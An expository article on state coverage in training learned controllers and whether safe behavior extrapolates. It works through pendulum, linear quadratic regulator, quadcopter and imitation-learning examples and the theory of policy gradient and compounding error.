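# State coverage in training and whether learned safe behavior extrapolates

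## Controllers, states and coverage

A controller is a rule that turns a description of the current situation into an action, such as how much torque a motor should apply, how far a steering wheel should turn, or what a chatbot should write next. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from a mathematical model of the machine. A learned controller is instead trained by trial and error or by copying an expert, and either way it gets feedback only on the situations that came up during training. State coverage is the extent to which those situations include the ones it may later have to handle. In use it will meet situations that training did not include, and researchers in control theory, robotics and language modeling have all asked whether it behaves safely there and how much that depends on what its training covered.

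Control theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, use different terms for the same things. Control theorists speak of controllers, systems and costs, while reinforcement learning researchers speak of policies, environments and rewards. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses "controller" and "policy" interchangeably, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

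### A pendulum with two starting angles

A small example can carry most of the ideas. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, simulate a pendulum with a weight at its end and a motor that can turn it. The aim is to get the weight to the top and keep it there. Two numbers describe the pendulum at any moment: its angle in radians, with 0 for hanging straight down and π (about 3.14) for upright, and its angular velocity. Together they form the *state*, meaning everything about the situation that determines what happens next once the action is known. The simulator needs nothing else to compute the following moment:

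- new angle = angle + 0.05 × velocity
- new velocity = velocity + 0.05 × (torque − 10 × sin(angle))

Here 0.05 is the length of a time step and 10 is the strength of gravity. The controller is a small neural network that takes the angle and velocity and returns a torque. A run lasts 100 steps, and its sequence of states and torques is called a *trajectory*. The cost at each step is the squared distance from the goal, (angle − π)² + velocity², and the total cost is the average of this over the run and the starting states.

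The pendulum always starts at rest. In training, it starts at 2.64 or 3.64 radians, about half a radian to either side of upright. Five other starts are used only for testing: 0 radians (at the bottom), 0.79 and 5.50 (partway up), and 1.57 and 4.71 (level with the pivot). Good performance on new states from the training distribution is ordinary generalization, while *extrapolation* is performance on states from a different distribution, such as the five test starts.

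*Policy gradient* methods train such a controller by trial and error. Each round runs the pendulum from both training starts with the network's current parameters w and adds up the cost J. The method then computes the gradient ∇J, which gives, for each parameter, how much the cost would change if that parameter rose slightly. It moves all the parameters a small step η in the direction that lowers the cost, replacing w with w − η∇J(w). In a simulator with known equations, the gradient can be computed with calculus. Elsewhere, an algorithm estimates it from sampled trajectories. In both cases the gradient contains information only about states on that round's trajectories, so if no run passes through the bottom position, J does not depend on what the controller would do there.

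*Imitation learning* trains the network without a cost function. An expert balances the pendulum, a computer records pairs of states and torques, and the network is trained to reproduce them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that the reward signal is often missing or unused because the goal is to replicate the expert. The training states are the ones the expert passed through. If the trained network strays from them, it can make mistakes that carry it further away, which is called compounding error.

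*Exploration* means reaching states that the current best behavior would not visit. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a common way to explore deliberately is to add noise to the policy. Exploration can also happen unintentionally. An untrained network usually returns torques near zero, so in the first rounds the pendulum falls from its start and passes through low angles that nobody selected for training.

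For a language model, the state is the text and tool results so far, and the action is what the model writes next. Some theoretical work instead treats a whole response as one action. For example, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses.

### Many controllers fit the same training data

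The simplest controller would be torque = a × (angle − π) + b × velocity, with two numbers, a and b, to learn. Suppose it gets feedback on a single action, taken when the pendulum is at rest half a radian from upright. The velocity is zero, so b has no effect. The feedback can determine a, but b could be −10 or 1,000 without changing the score. A training problem with more than one perfect solution is *underdetermined*. The pendulum's real network has several thousand parameters instead of two, which leaves far more freedom to vary them without changing the score.

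The usual training cost does not penalize what a controller does outside the two training starts, and Razin and colleagues built a controller that exploits this. They kept the usual cost for the training starts and added a second term, with a weight of 0.1, that favored letting the pendulum hang when it began from any of the five test starts. The resulting controller balances the pendulum from 2.64 and 3.64 radians and leaves it hanging from every other start.

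Nobody would train a controller that way in practice, but ordinary training also ends at one member of the same large set of solutions, and the training cost does not determine which. The starting parameters, the update rule and the trajectories that arose during training all affect the outcome. Theorists call this tendency toward some solutions over others the *implicit bias* of the training method. For linear controllers, Razin and colleagues linked its effect on unseen starting states to how much the system explores during training.

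The gap follows from how the objective is defined. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, for prediction tasks, that an objective measuring error on the training distribution does not determine performance on any other distribution. The standard remedy, a test on data held back from training, does not close the gap. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out scores. Testing a controller from held-out starts at 2.7 or 3.5 radians, between the two training angles, would reveal little about its behavior from a start at the bottom.

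A controller's *default behavior* is what it does in states where training gave no signal. If a linear controller's parameters start at zero and it never receives a gradient along some direction, it keeps applying zero torque along that direction. A language model's default is richer because it inherits a *pretraining prior*, the behavior it learned from large amounts of text before any safety training. Whether a default is safe depends on the system around it. Zero torque is harmless while the pendulum hangs at the bottom, but lets the weight drop when it is near the top.

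### Four meanings of coverage

Researchers use the word "coverage" for at least four quantities, and training can supply plenty of one and very little of another.

*State coverage*, in the narrow sense, counts individual states. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines coverage as the extent to which data spread across the possible combinations of state and action. For the pendulum, one could divide the plane of angles and velocities into small cells and count how many the training trajectories enter, and with which torques. A stricter measure, *concentrability*, compares how often the data contain a state and action with how often some policy would visit them, and takes the worst discrepancy. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents it as a natural requirement for reinforcement learning, where a new controller may visit states that the old data barely cover. Exploration during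 training can extend state coverage only to reachable states, which *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) defines as those that some sequence of actions has a nonzero chance of reaching from the training starts.

*Feature coverage* is a weaker requirement. The data must contain states whose features, the numbers that describe them to the controller, span the whole space. Measured from upright, the pendulum's two training starts are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). They lie on one line, so they cover the angle direction but not velocity, which only the motion that follows can supply. Adding one state with nonzero velocity would complete the directions. For the two-number controller above, correct torques at two states in different directions determine a and b, and therefore the torque everywhere, even though those two states would be almost no coverage by a count of cells. This holds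 because the controller is linear in its features. A neural network can match the correct torques at both states and still produce arbitrary torques between them.

*Environment coverage* concerns the variety of tasks or worlds. A pendulum with a heavier weight is a different environment, because no torque can change its mass. Weltevrede and colleagues give the example of a change in a game's background color, which no move by the player can cause. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalizes the setting with one set of environments for training and another for testing, with no further learning allowed during testing. For language models that act through tools, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for broad, non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and phrasings, so state coverage is part of the same requirement.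 *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) describes the typical practice as training on a narrow set of tasks and then deploying across far broader and shifting environments.

*Response coverage* is a property of a language model's own output. Huang and colleagues define it using the probability p that the model gives a best possible response to a prompt. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get one, and their measure is the average of 1/p over prompts, so a smaller value means better coverage. A model that gives a best response half the time on one prompt and once in a hundred attempts on another scores (2 + 100)/2 = 51, nearly all of it from the harder prompt. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity, the coverage profile, which is the share of responses drawn from a reference distribution that are at least N times less likely under the model than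 under the reference.

Response coverage matters for training because the model learns from its own samples. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a batch with no correct answers produces an estimated gradient of zero, and the model learns nothing from it. But response coverage is measured on a given set of prompts, so a model can score very well without having seen any prompt like the ones it will face.

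The other measures can also vary independently. A long, erratic run of one pendulum gives high state coverage but an environment coverage of one. If a thousand different pendulums each follow only their best path to the top, state coverage is low even though environment coverage is high.

### Low cost and safety

The pendulum's cost measures only distance from upright. If a shelf of glasses stood beside the pendulum, making angles around 1.57 forbidden, the cost would not change. From the bottom, swinging into the shelf would even have a lower cost than swinging the other way, because the formula sets the goal at π alone. The other swing ends at −π, which is physically the same upright position but 2π away by the formula. A controller could therefore score close to perfectly and break the glasses on every run from that start.

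Adding a penalty for hitting the shelf helps but does not guarantee safety. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent may still choose a collision with a 100-point penalty if enough reward lies beyond it, if the penalty has the wrong scale, or if the agent's estimate of future reward extrapolates badly. The alternative is to specify what must not happen separately from what is wanted. Brunke and colleagues do this with a cost function for the task and a separate set of safety constraints, which they grade by strength. A hard constraint must hold at every step, a probabilistic one must hold with at least a chosen probability, and a soft one is only encouraged, for instance by a penalty or by a limit on the expected total of violations.

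The differences are large in practice. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common versions, from a cap on the expected total of a safety cost over a run to a limit that must hold at every step with probability one. Under a cap of one forbidden step per run on average, a controller can behave perfectly in 99 runs and spend 50 steps among the glasses in the hundredth, because its average is only 0.5. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts an expected-cost limit and states that it does not bound the cost of every individual trajectory. A tight enough cap on the average does still make violations rare, because the chance of entering the forbidden region during a run cannot exceed the expected number of steps inside it. A cap of 0.01 steps therefore keeps that chance to one run in a hundred or less.

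These limits also hold only for the starting states included in the average. Low average cost from unseen starting states is good evidence that the controller's competence extrapolates, but it is weaker evidence about safety unless the experimenters also counted how often the controller entered forbidden states.

### Why dangerous states are scarce in training

Good behavior avoids states near failure. An expert who balances a pendulum well never lets it fall far, so recordings of the expert contain few recoveries from a fall. A controller that learns by trial and error also tends to visit fewer of these states as it improves. Weltevrede and colleagues note that for a single fixed task, a controller needs to act well only in the states along its best trajectories, and that learning about other states would be wasted effort. This holds as long as the task stays fixed. Punishing failure can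 further narrow the range of states in the data. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) illustrates this with an agent on a small grid that moves back and forth between two squares to avoid danger and never reaches its goal.

Visiting dangerous states can also damage hardware. A simulated pendulum can fall a million times unharmed, but a real robot breaks, which is why Brunke and colleagues want constraints to hold during learning as well as after it. Wachi and colleagues observe that many algorithms assume an agent can get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails where a catastrophic action leaves no way to recover. A run that ends in a wreck provides data on the moments before it and none on what to do afterwards. However, a method that keeps training safer also records fewer dangerous states.

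Other states are simply rare in training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) describes agents that, in a new environment, end up in poor positions that simple exploration of the training environments seldom reaches. A controller can have the least practice at recovering in the states where it most needs to recover.

### Three questions for the evidence

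Coverage is unnecessary if controllers behave safely, and not just by luck, in regions that no training trajectory reached. Either a helpful default or structure shared by the seen and unseen states could make this happen. Whether coverage is necessary may also depend on how it is measured, since a linear controller can learn without visiting most individual states but still need training data in every direction of the state space.

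A controller might still behave badly in a region it visited many times in training, because the cost function left out something that mattered, as with the shelf, or because even those visits were too few for it to learn the right action. Behavior learned in one region might also change what the controller does in another.

Repairing a failure by adding coverage does not prove that coverage was necessary, because the extra data might fix a controller that a better default would also have kept safe. A successful repair is still stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of two finished systems, provided the experimenters change the training states and hold the rest constant. Adding coverage also has drawbacks, such as extra samples, broken equipment or worse performance elsewhere, that can decide whether anyone would use it.

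## Linear controllers trained by policy gradient

For a linear system with a linear controller, one can prove whether training must reach a region before the controller behaves well there. Razin and colleagues showed that policy gradient changes such a controller only along directions that its training trajectories reached. In their examples, the trajectories reach new directions because the controller is still bad, so a controller that starts out good on its training states can learn less about other states.

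### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a central problem of control theory. The state x is a list of D numbers that changes from one step to the next by the rule

x_h = A x_(h−1) + B u_(h−1)

Here u is the action, the matrix A describes what the system does by itself, and the matrix B describes how the action moves the state. The cost of a run is a sum of squares of the states and actions. Engineers also use LQR for nonlinear machines by approximating the machine with a linear system and repeatedly updating the approximation.

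The controller is a matrix K that turns the state into an action, u = Kx. Substituting this into the rule gives x_h = (A + BK) x_(h−1). The matrix M = A + BK describes the system and controller together, so a run visits x_0, Mx_0, M²x_0 and so on, up to a horizon of H steps.

Earlier analyses of policy gradient on LQR typically assumed that the cost penalizes actions and that the initial states used in training span the state space, meaning that every state is a weighted sum of them. Under those assumptions, only one controller minimizes the training cost, and it is also optimal from every other initial state. To study extrapolation, Razin and colleagues dropped both assumptions. Their initial training states do not span the state space, and their cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states, with no penalty on actions. They also assumed that the controller can push the state in any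 direction. They started training at K = 0, a controller that takes no action.

When the cost function doesn't penalize actions, the best controller drives the state to zero in a single step, which engineers call deadbeat control. A controller minimizes the training cost exactly when Mx = 0 for every training start x. This condition doesn't constrain K in directions outside the span of the training starts, so infinitely many controllers satisfy it.

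To compare them, Razin and colleagues take a set of test states of length one that are perpendicular to each other and to every training start. They define two measures:

- The *optimality measure* is the average of |Mx|² over the test states. It shows how much of an unseen state is left after one step.
- The *cost measure* is the average cost of full runs from the test states, minus the lowest possible cost. It also includes what happens later in the run.

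To put the two measures on a common scale, each is divided by the score of a baseline controller that cancels the training starts perfectly and applies zero control in every perpendicular direction. A ratio of 1 means no extrapolation, and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

### Why unvisited directions keep their starting control

The proof follows from the form of the gradient. For the cost above it is

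∇J(K) = 2Bᵀ × (G_0 S_0 + G_1 S_1 + … + G_(H−1) S_(H−1))

The matrix G_h is built from powers of M and describes how the action at step h affects the later cost. S_h is the average of x_h x_hᵀ over the training runs, where x_h is the state at step h. Multiplying x xᵀ by a state v gives x scaled by the inner product of x and v. If v is perpendicular to every visited state, these inner products are all zero and the gradient maps v to zero. The gradient's rows therefore lie in the span of the visited states.

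Each update subtracts a multiple of the gradient from K, so it leaves Kv unchanged. Since K starts at zero, Kv stays zero. This part of the proof holds for any B and any weighting of the squared state in the cost.

The relevant coverage here is the span of the visited states, which is the feature coverage of the previous section. The theorem also depends on the starting controller. By the same argument, training leaves K unchanged along any unvisited direction, whatever its initial value. Training can therefore improve the control along a direction only if the visited states cover it, but a good initial value could make the behavior there acceptable without coverage.

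In some systems, no choice of training starts leads to exploration. If A and B are both the identity matrix, a state stays where it is without control, and every training trajectory remains in the span of the training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that the optimality measure then stays at 1 and the cost measure at H throughout training. Zero control is fairly harmless in that system, because an unseen state stays constant instead of growing. If A were 1.1 times the identity, the same argument would apply, but an unseen state would grow by 10% per step, to more than 100 times its original size after 50 steps.

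### A two-dimensional example

The whole process can be worked out by hand for two dimensions and two steps when B is the identity, which means the action is added to the state. Training always starts from e1 = (1, 0), and the unseen test state is e2 = (0, 1).

Suppose first that A is the identity. Before training, a run from e1 stays at e1. Policy gradient learns to cancel e1, but training only visits multiples of e1, so the control at e2 stays at zero. A run from e2 therefore never moves, and the error ratio remains 1.

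Now let A swap the two coordinates, so that it sends e1 to e2 and e2 to e1. Razin and colleagues call this a shift system. The uncontrolled run from e1 is now e1, e2, e1, which covers both directions. Let p be the strength of the transition from e1 to e2 and q the strength of the transition back, so that M sends e1 to p × e2 and e2 to q × e1. The training cost is

J = 1 + p² + p²q²

and its gradient is 2p(1 + q²) for p and 2p²q for q. Both p and q start at 1, which gives gradients of 4 and 2. The first is larger because the action at e1 affects both later states, while the action at e2 affects only the last one. One update with step size 1/4 lowers p to 0 and q to 0.5. The new controller sends e1 directly to zero, as the training cost requires, and sends e2 to 0.5 × e1. Since the baseline sends e2 to e1 at full length, the error ratio is 0.5² = 0.25.

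Training stops there. A run from e1 now visits the states e1, 0, 0, so it no longer reaches e2, and the other half of the error at e2 remains.

Both gradients contain the factor p, which measures how badly the controller handles its training start. If training begins with a controller that is already perfect on e1 and gives zero control on e2, then p = 0 and q = 1. The gradient is then zero, and policy gradient learns nothing about e2, because exploration comes from the controller's bad behavior at the beginning of training.

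The effect is gradual. If p starts at 0.1, so that the initial controller already cancels 90% of e1, training with very small steps ends with an error ratio of 0.995. The ratio also depends on step size. Very small steps from p = q = 1 end with q near 0.75 and a ratio of about 0.57, compared with 0.25 for the single large step. Training reaches the same minimal cost on e1 in all these cases.

### Longer runs and random systems

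The shift system extends to D dimensions by sending e1 to e2, e2 to e3 and so on, with the last direction returning to e1. Razin and colleagues analyze training from e1 alone, with a horizon H that is a multiple of D. At a step size of 1/(H²/D + H), a single update reaches the minimal training cost, and both error ratios are at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

For D = H = 2 this bound is 4/16 = 0.25, exactly the ratio in the example.

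The derivation also gives the remaining error in each direction. After the update, the controller maps e_d to the next direction, scaled by 2(d − 1)/(H + D). With five dimensions and five steps, the factors for e2 to e5 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The update makes smaller corrections in directions that the run reaches later, because fewer costs follow them. The average of the squared factors is 0.30, well under the bound of 0.64. A run of 50 steps passes through each direction ten times and lowers the average to about 0.01, but extrapolation becomes perfect only as the horizon goes to infinity.

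These numbers depend on the cost function as well as on coverage. If the cost includes only the first coordinate of the state, extrapolation in the shift system is perfect even with a finite horizon. In the two-dimensional case, the cost becomes 1 + p²q², its gradients with respect to p and q both equal 2, and one step of size 1/2 sets both parameters to zero. Training visits the same states as before, but both actions now receive equal credit for the cost.

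The shift system was designed for exploration, so Razin and colleagues also studied random systems. They drew each entry of A independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√D. With probability one, the first D states of an uncontrolled run of such a system from any nonzero start span the whole space. A random system therefore almost always meets the necessary condition for extrapolation if the run is long enough.

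Their theorem says that, on average over random systems, one gradient step η lowers the error ratio to at most

1 − η × H(H − 1)/D

The theorem guarantees only an extremely small improvement in the ratio. The largest step size it allows shrinks faster than exponentially as the horizon grows. For D = H = 5, that step size is about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the guaranteed improvement is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A second version of the theorem holds with high probability for a single random system, but only in very high dimensions. With a horizon of two steps, one training start and a 10% chance of failure, D must be at least 12,601.

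The paper lists other limits of the theorem. It covers only the first gradient step, only the optimality measure and only Gaussian systems. It shows that exploration in a typical system pushes the controller in the right direction, but experiments are needed to determine how far training goes in that direction.

### The smallest controller fails to extrapolate

The same paper contradicts a common intuition about learning. In linear regression with more parameters than data, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters. Theorists often use this tendency toward small solutions to explain why trained models do well on new data.

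In the LQR problem with no penalty on actions, the controller with the smallest norm among those that minimize the training cost is the baseline, which does not extrapolate at all. Each row of K is the sum of a part in the span of the training starts and a part perpendicular to it. The condition Mx = 0 on the training starts determines the first part completely and does not constrain the second. Since the second part only adds to the norm, the smallest-norm solution sets it to zero, so the controller applies no control in unseen directions.

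Policy gradient does not generally end at this minimum-norm controller. In regression, the training inputs are fixed, so the gradient stays in their span. In control, the controller's actions produce new inputs, and updates on those inputs add a component perpendicular to that span. In the two-dimensional shift example, the trained controller has a squared norm of 1.25, compared with 1 for the minimum-norm controller. The extra 0.25 comes from the useful control at e2. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on the size of K, as is common in machine learning, would therefore make the minimum-norm controller the best one, even though it does not extrapolate.

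Penalizing actions can have the opposite effect. Razin and colleagues analyze the shift system with an infinite horizon and equal weight on squared states and squared actions. With this penalty, the best action cancels about 62% of the state instead of all of it. The rest moves to the next direction, so even an optimal run from e1 passes through every direction. Only one controller is optimal along that run, and it is also optimal from every other start. The same penalty does not help in the identity system, where the run from e1 stays on the line through e1. Good behavior can thus produce the needed state coverage, but only if the system moves the state into new directions while the controller is still reducing it.

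### Simulations of linear systems

The main simulations used five dimensions and a horizon of five steps. Razin and colleagues trained controllers on the first few coordinate directions, tested them on the others, and reported the median of 20 runs with different random seeds. Training took 100,000 updates. The step size was 0.001, far larger than the theorem for random systems allows. The median training cost came within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum for every type of system, so almost all the difference between controllers was in how they handled the unseen directions.

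Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate at all. Those for the shift and random systems extrapolated substantially but imperfectly. Random systems often did worse than the shift system, which the theory does not explain. Extrapolation depended on exploration in the same way with 40 dimensions and 40 steps. It was significantly better when B and the cost weights were random as well as A than when only A was random, which the paper also leaves unexplained.

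Extending the horizon from five to eight steps improved extrapolation, as the shift analysis predicts. With five dimensions, however, training was unreliable at horizons much longer than eight steps. Long uncontrolled runs provide more exploration but can also make training unstable.

These experiments are strong causal evidence because they varied the type of system while keeping the training method and initial training states the same. They do not fully separate the effect of exploration from the effects of A's other properties, because changing the system also changes how hard each unseen state is to control.

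### The pendulum and the quadcopter

The proofs do not cover neural networks or nonlinear machines, so Razin and colleagues tested two such machines in simulation. The first was the pendulum from the previous section, which falls through lower angles in the early rounds of training. After training, the controller brought it from each of five unseen starting states to between 3.10 and 3.18 radians (upright is 3.14), almost at rest. These figures come from the controller with the median extrapolation score in five training runs.

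The second experiment used a small quadcopter. Its state has 12 numbers: three for position, three for tilt and six for the corresponding velocities. The goal was to hover at 1 meter. Training used seven starting states at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 meters, and the main test used five at 0.5 meters. Each run lasted 50 steps, or one second of simulated time.

The paper describes extrapolation in both problems as near-perfect, but the quadcopter's final states are more mixed. From three of the five lower starts, it ended within 0.04 meters of the target height. From another, it reached 0.88 meters. From the last, it was back at 0.50 meters, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at 3.2 meters per second.

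A further experiment added five starts at 0.25 meters. From all five, the quadcopter was still falling at 1.4 meters per second or more when the run ended. The paper reports that extrapolation gets weaker with distance from the training starts.

The scoring understates some of these failures. The cost function gives errors in tilt and velocity only one hundredth of the weight of errors in position, so falling at 3 meters per second adds as much as being 0.3 meters out of place. The comparison is also generous because the baseline is a network deliberately trained to bring the quadcopter to the ground from the test starts, whereas the baseline in the linear experiments applies zero control in unseen directions. A score near zero therefore means only that ordinary training avoided that outcome, and the aircraft could still be unsafe.

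Another quadcopter experiment does not fit a simple reading of the theory. Four of its five training starts were half a meter to one side of the target, and the test starts were at other horizontal distances, up to 1.25 meters. An uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down, so early failures would not carry it outward to the more distant starts. The trained controller still brought the aircraft to within about 0.2 meters of the target position from every test start, although from the two most distant it ended tilted by more than 55 degrees.

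The network therefore did not need to visit a region to behave usefully there. It may have learned a rule for horizontal errors that carried over to larger ones, much as a linear controller's would. Razin and colleagues conclude that a better measure of exploration is needed for nonlinear systems than whether a trajectory passed through a state.

These quadcopter controllers were also trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's updates, while the proofs cover only plain gradient steps. The pendulum experiment used plain steps.

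### Later work on neural controllers

In *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026) analyze a neural controller for a system whose state is a single number x. Each unit in their network outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Without constant offsets, such a network reduces to two numbers, a gain K1 that multiplies positive x and a gain K2 that multiplies negative x.

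The gradient for each gain is proportional to the discounted sum of squared states that trajectories visit on its side of zero. The paper assumes that training includes starting states on both sides. If trajectories never visited one side, the gradient for that side's gain would be zero.

In their first simulation, the system is x_(t+1) = 1.1x_t + 0.1u_t. The initial gain of −1.05 shrinks the state by 0.5% per step, and the optimal gain of about −8.2 shrinks it by 72%. Neither gain makes the state change sign. If every training run started from a positive state and small gradient steps adjusted K1 and K2 directly, K1 would approach −8.2 while K2 stayed at −1.05. Negative states would still shrink slowly, because the initial gain was already stabilizing. A gain that made the state overshoot zero would cause it to alternate between positive and negative, and both gains would then receive feedback.

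The separation is not quite complete in the network itself, because a unit can switch sides during training and take its contribution with it. Training on positive states can therefore change the control applied in negative ones. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe bound this effect, and in their simulation with 500 units it appeared only in the first update.

The main theorem shows that, given a stabilizing initial controller, a wide enough network, and suitable initial weights and step sizes, every controller produced during training keeps the system stable with high probability, and the cost converges to the optimum. The guarantee on the accuracy of the gains weakens as starting states on one side become rarer or closer to zero.

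*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) studies recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The networks must bring a moving mass to rest at a target while observing only the mass's position. Like Razin and colleagues, Ger and Barak use policy gradient and do not penalize actions.

In the first stage of training, the cost falls quickly as the network learns to push against the current position. This policy makes the mass oscillate with growing swings. If the push is k times the position, each step multiplies the swings by √(1 + k), which exceeds 1 for any positive k. With k = 0.01, the swings grow by about 28% over a training run of 50 steps and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The network becomes stable only later, after it has learned to infer velocity. A controller can therefore have a low cost over the training horizon and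 still fail soon after it. Ger and Barak drew the starting states for training from a full square of positions and velocities, so the experiment provides little evidence about unseen starting states.

The untrained network also matters because its early behavior determines the first data in reinforcement learning, as *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) points out. In the paper's toy model, a fixed random network produces trajectories that keep moving in one direction, while drawing a new random network at every step produces trajectories that wander. Two architectures could therefore begin training with different coverage even from the same starting states.

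### Noise, safety and the choice of starts

The proofs of Razin and colleagues assume that the system has no noise, which matters most for the negative result. In the identity system, small random pushes in all directions would move the state off the line through e1, and the gradient would then contain information about e2. The proofs also use exact gradients. Algorithms that estimate the gradient from samples commonly vary their actions at random, which is also a form of exploration. The theory does not cover this deliberate exploration, so its negative result does not show that such methods would fail.

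It also has no safety constraints, so no state is forbidden and a run that goes badly has no consequence beyond its contribution to J. Yet the controller learns about unseen directions from these runs, and on a real machine they could cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. Starting from a safe controller avoids some of that damage but, as the two-dimensional example shows, can also remove the exploration.

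Razin and colleagues hypothesize that choosing initial training states based on the exploration they produce could greatly improve real controllers, but they did not develop or test a method for doing so. Their linear examples suggest that the benefit would depend on the system. A single well-placed initial state reaches every direction in the shift system, while full coverage in the identity system takes as many initial states as there are dimensions, because each one covers only its own direction.

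## Controllers that copy an expert

In the two-dimensional example above, policy gradient learned nothing about new directions when it began with a controller that was already perfect on its training start. Imitation learning has this problem from the outset because its data come from an expert, who seldom has to recover from a mistake.

### An expert with nothing to correct

In a simple example, the state is a single number that follows the rule x_(t+1) = 1.2x_t + u_t, where u_t is the control action. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20% per step. The expert applies u = −1.2x, which cancels any deviation in one step. If the state starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the expert's action is always 0, so a recording of any length contains only one distinct state-action pair, (0, 0).

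A controller that always does nothing fits this recording perfectly. But after a push of 0.001, which the expert would cancel at once, the state grows to about 9 in 50 steps under this controller. Testing it on more recordings of the same expert would not reveal the problem, because they contain the same state-action pair.

The experimenter can recover the missing slope by disturbing the expert's actions as the machine executes them. Suppose the first disturbance is 0.05. The state moves to 0.05, the expert responds with −0.06, and dividing the response by the state gives the slope, −1.2. The recording has to contain the action the expert intended. If the next disturbance is −0.03, the machine executes −0.09, and a controller fitted to that number would learn a slope of −1.8. Such errors average out over many steps, but the intended action gives the right slope immediately. One disturbed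 step is enough only because the controller is linear.

### Compounding error in a stable system

Researchers measure an imitator's error in two ways. Its error on the expert's states is the difference between its actions and the expert's along the recorded trajectories. Its execution error is how much its states and actions, or its cost, differ from the expert's when it runs the machine itself. Compounding error is the growth from the error on the expert's states to the execution error. It is exponential if the ratio of execution error to error on the expert's states grows like C^H for some C above 1, where H is the number of steps.

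Whether errors grow depends on stability. Control theorists call a system *incrementally stable* if any two of its runs satisfy

|x_t − x′_t| ≤ Cρ^(t−1) |x_1 − x′_1| + C × Σ ρ^(t−1−k) |u_k − u′_k|

where the sum covers all steps k before t, C is at least 1, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The effect of any difference in starting state or action therefore fades over time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a constant action error of 0.01 can never move the state by more than 0.05. A system is open-loop stable if this holds when the actions ignore the state, and closed-loop stable if it holds with a controller reacting to the state. The example above is closed-loop stable with the expert but open-loop unstable.

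One might expect imitation to be safe if the system is stable both with the expert and without it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that it need not be. Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. For one choice of their parameter, the systems are:

- System 1: new x = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and new y = −0.75x + v
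- System 2: new x = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and new y = v

The state is (x, y) and the action is (u, v). Both systems settle to zero without control. Each has its own expert, which brings the state to zero in one step. Suppose the recordings near zero contain only states with x = 0. In those states, both experts choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, so the learner cannot tell which system it is in.

A smooth imitator copies this reaction to y and must also have some reaction to x, say u = ax − 0.75y. The reaction to y cancels y's effect on x, so x is multiplied at each step by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2. These factors are 2.375 apart, so at least one has a size of 1.1875 or more. In that system, an error of 0.001 grows to at least about 5.4 in 50 steps.

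Both systems would have been stable if the controller had done nothing. In system 1, the influence of y kept x stable, and the imitator removed that influence without learning the rest of the expert's behavior.

The full construction adds a nonlinear first step that no learner can copy exactly from a finite number of recordings. The learner's mistake on this step creates the initial error in x. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a cap. This factor is about 11 for H = 50 steps and 17,000 for H = 200.

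The result applies to every learning method that returns a "simple" controller, including methods with access to the cost function. A simple controller is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. The result assumes that the dynamics are unknown, because a learner with access to them could limit its search to controllers that keep the system stable.

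In simulations of such a system, the learned controllers performed worse in execution as training continued, even though their error on held-out expert data kept falling. The usual measure of progress therefore improved while the controllers became more dangerous. Purely random actions avoided exponential error and did better than every learned controller.

### Unstable systems and discrete actions

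If the system may be unstable without control, any learner that only receives recordings has error that grows exponentially with the number of steps H in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this holds even if the learner can return controllers that are random, discontinuous or dependent on the whole history. The worst-case execution error is still at least proportional to 2^H (about a million for 20 steps) times the error on the expert's states, until it reaches a constant.

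This theorem applies only when the state has many dimensions, at least 37 for a task of 50 steps. When the state is a single number, a controller can sometimes succeed without the missing data. Suppose the learner does not know whether a system multiplies its state x by 1.2 or −1.2 at each step before adding the control input u. A controller that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings the state to zero within two steps in both cases.

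The same paper also shows that plain supervised copying, known as *behavior cloning*, can avoid exponential error even in systems that are unstable without control. The result assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, that the states the expert visits are sufficiently spread out at every step after the first, and that the expert and the imitator are both smooth. Under these assumptions, coverage is sufficient, and the bound on execution error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The impossibility result shows that some change to the data is necessary in the worst case, but not that every unstable system needs one.

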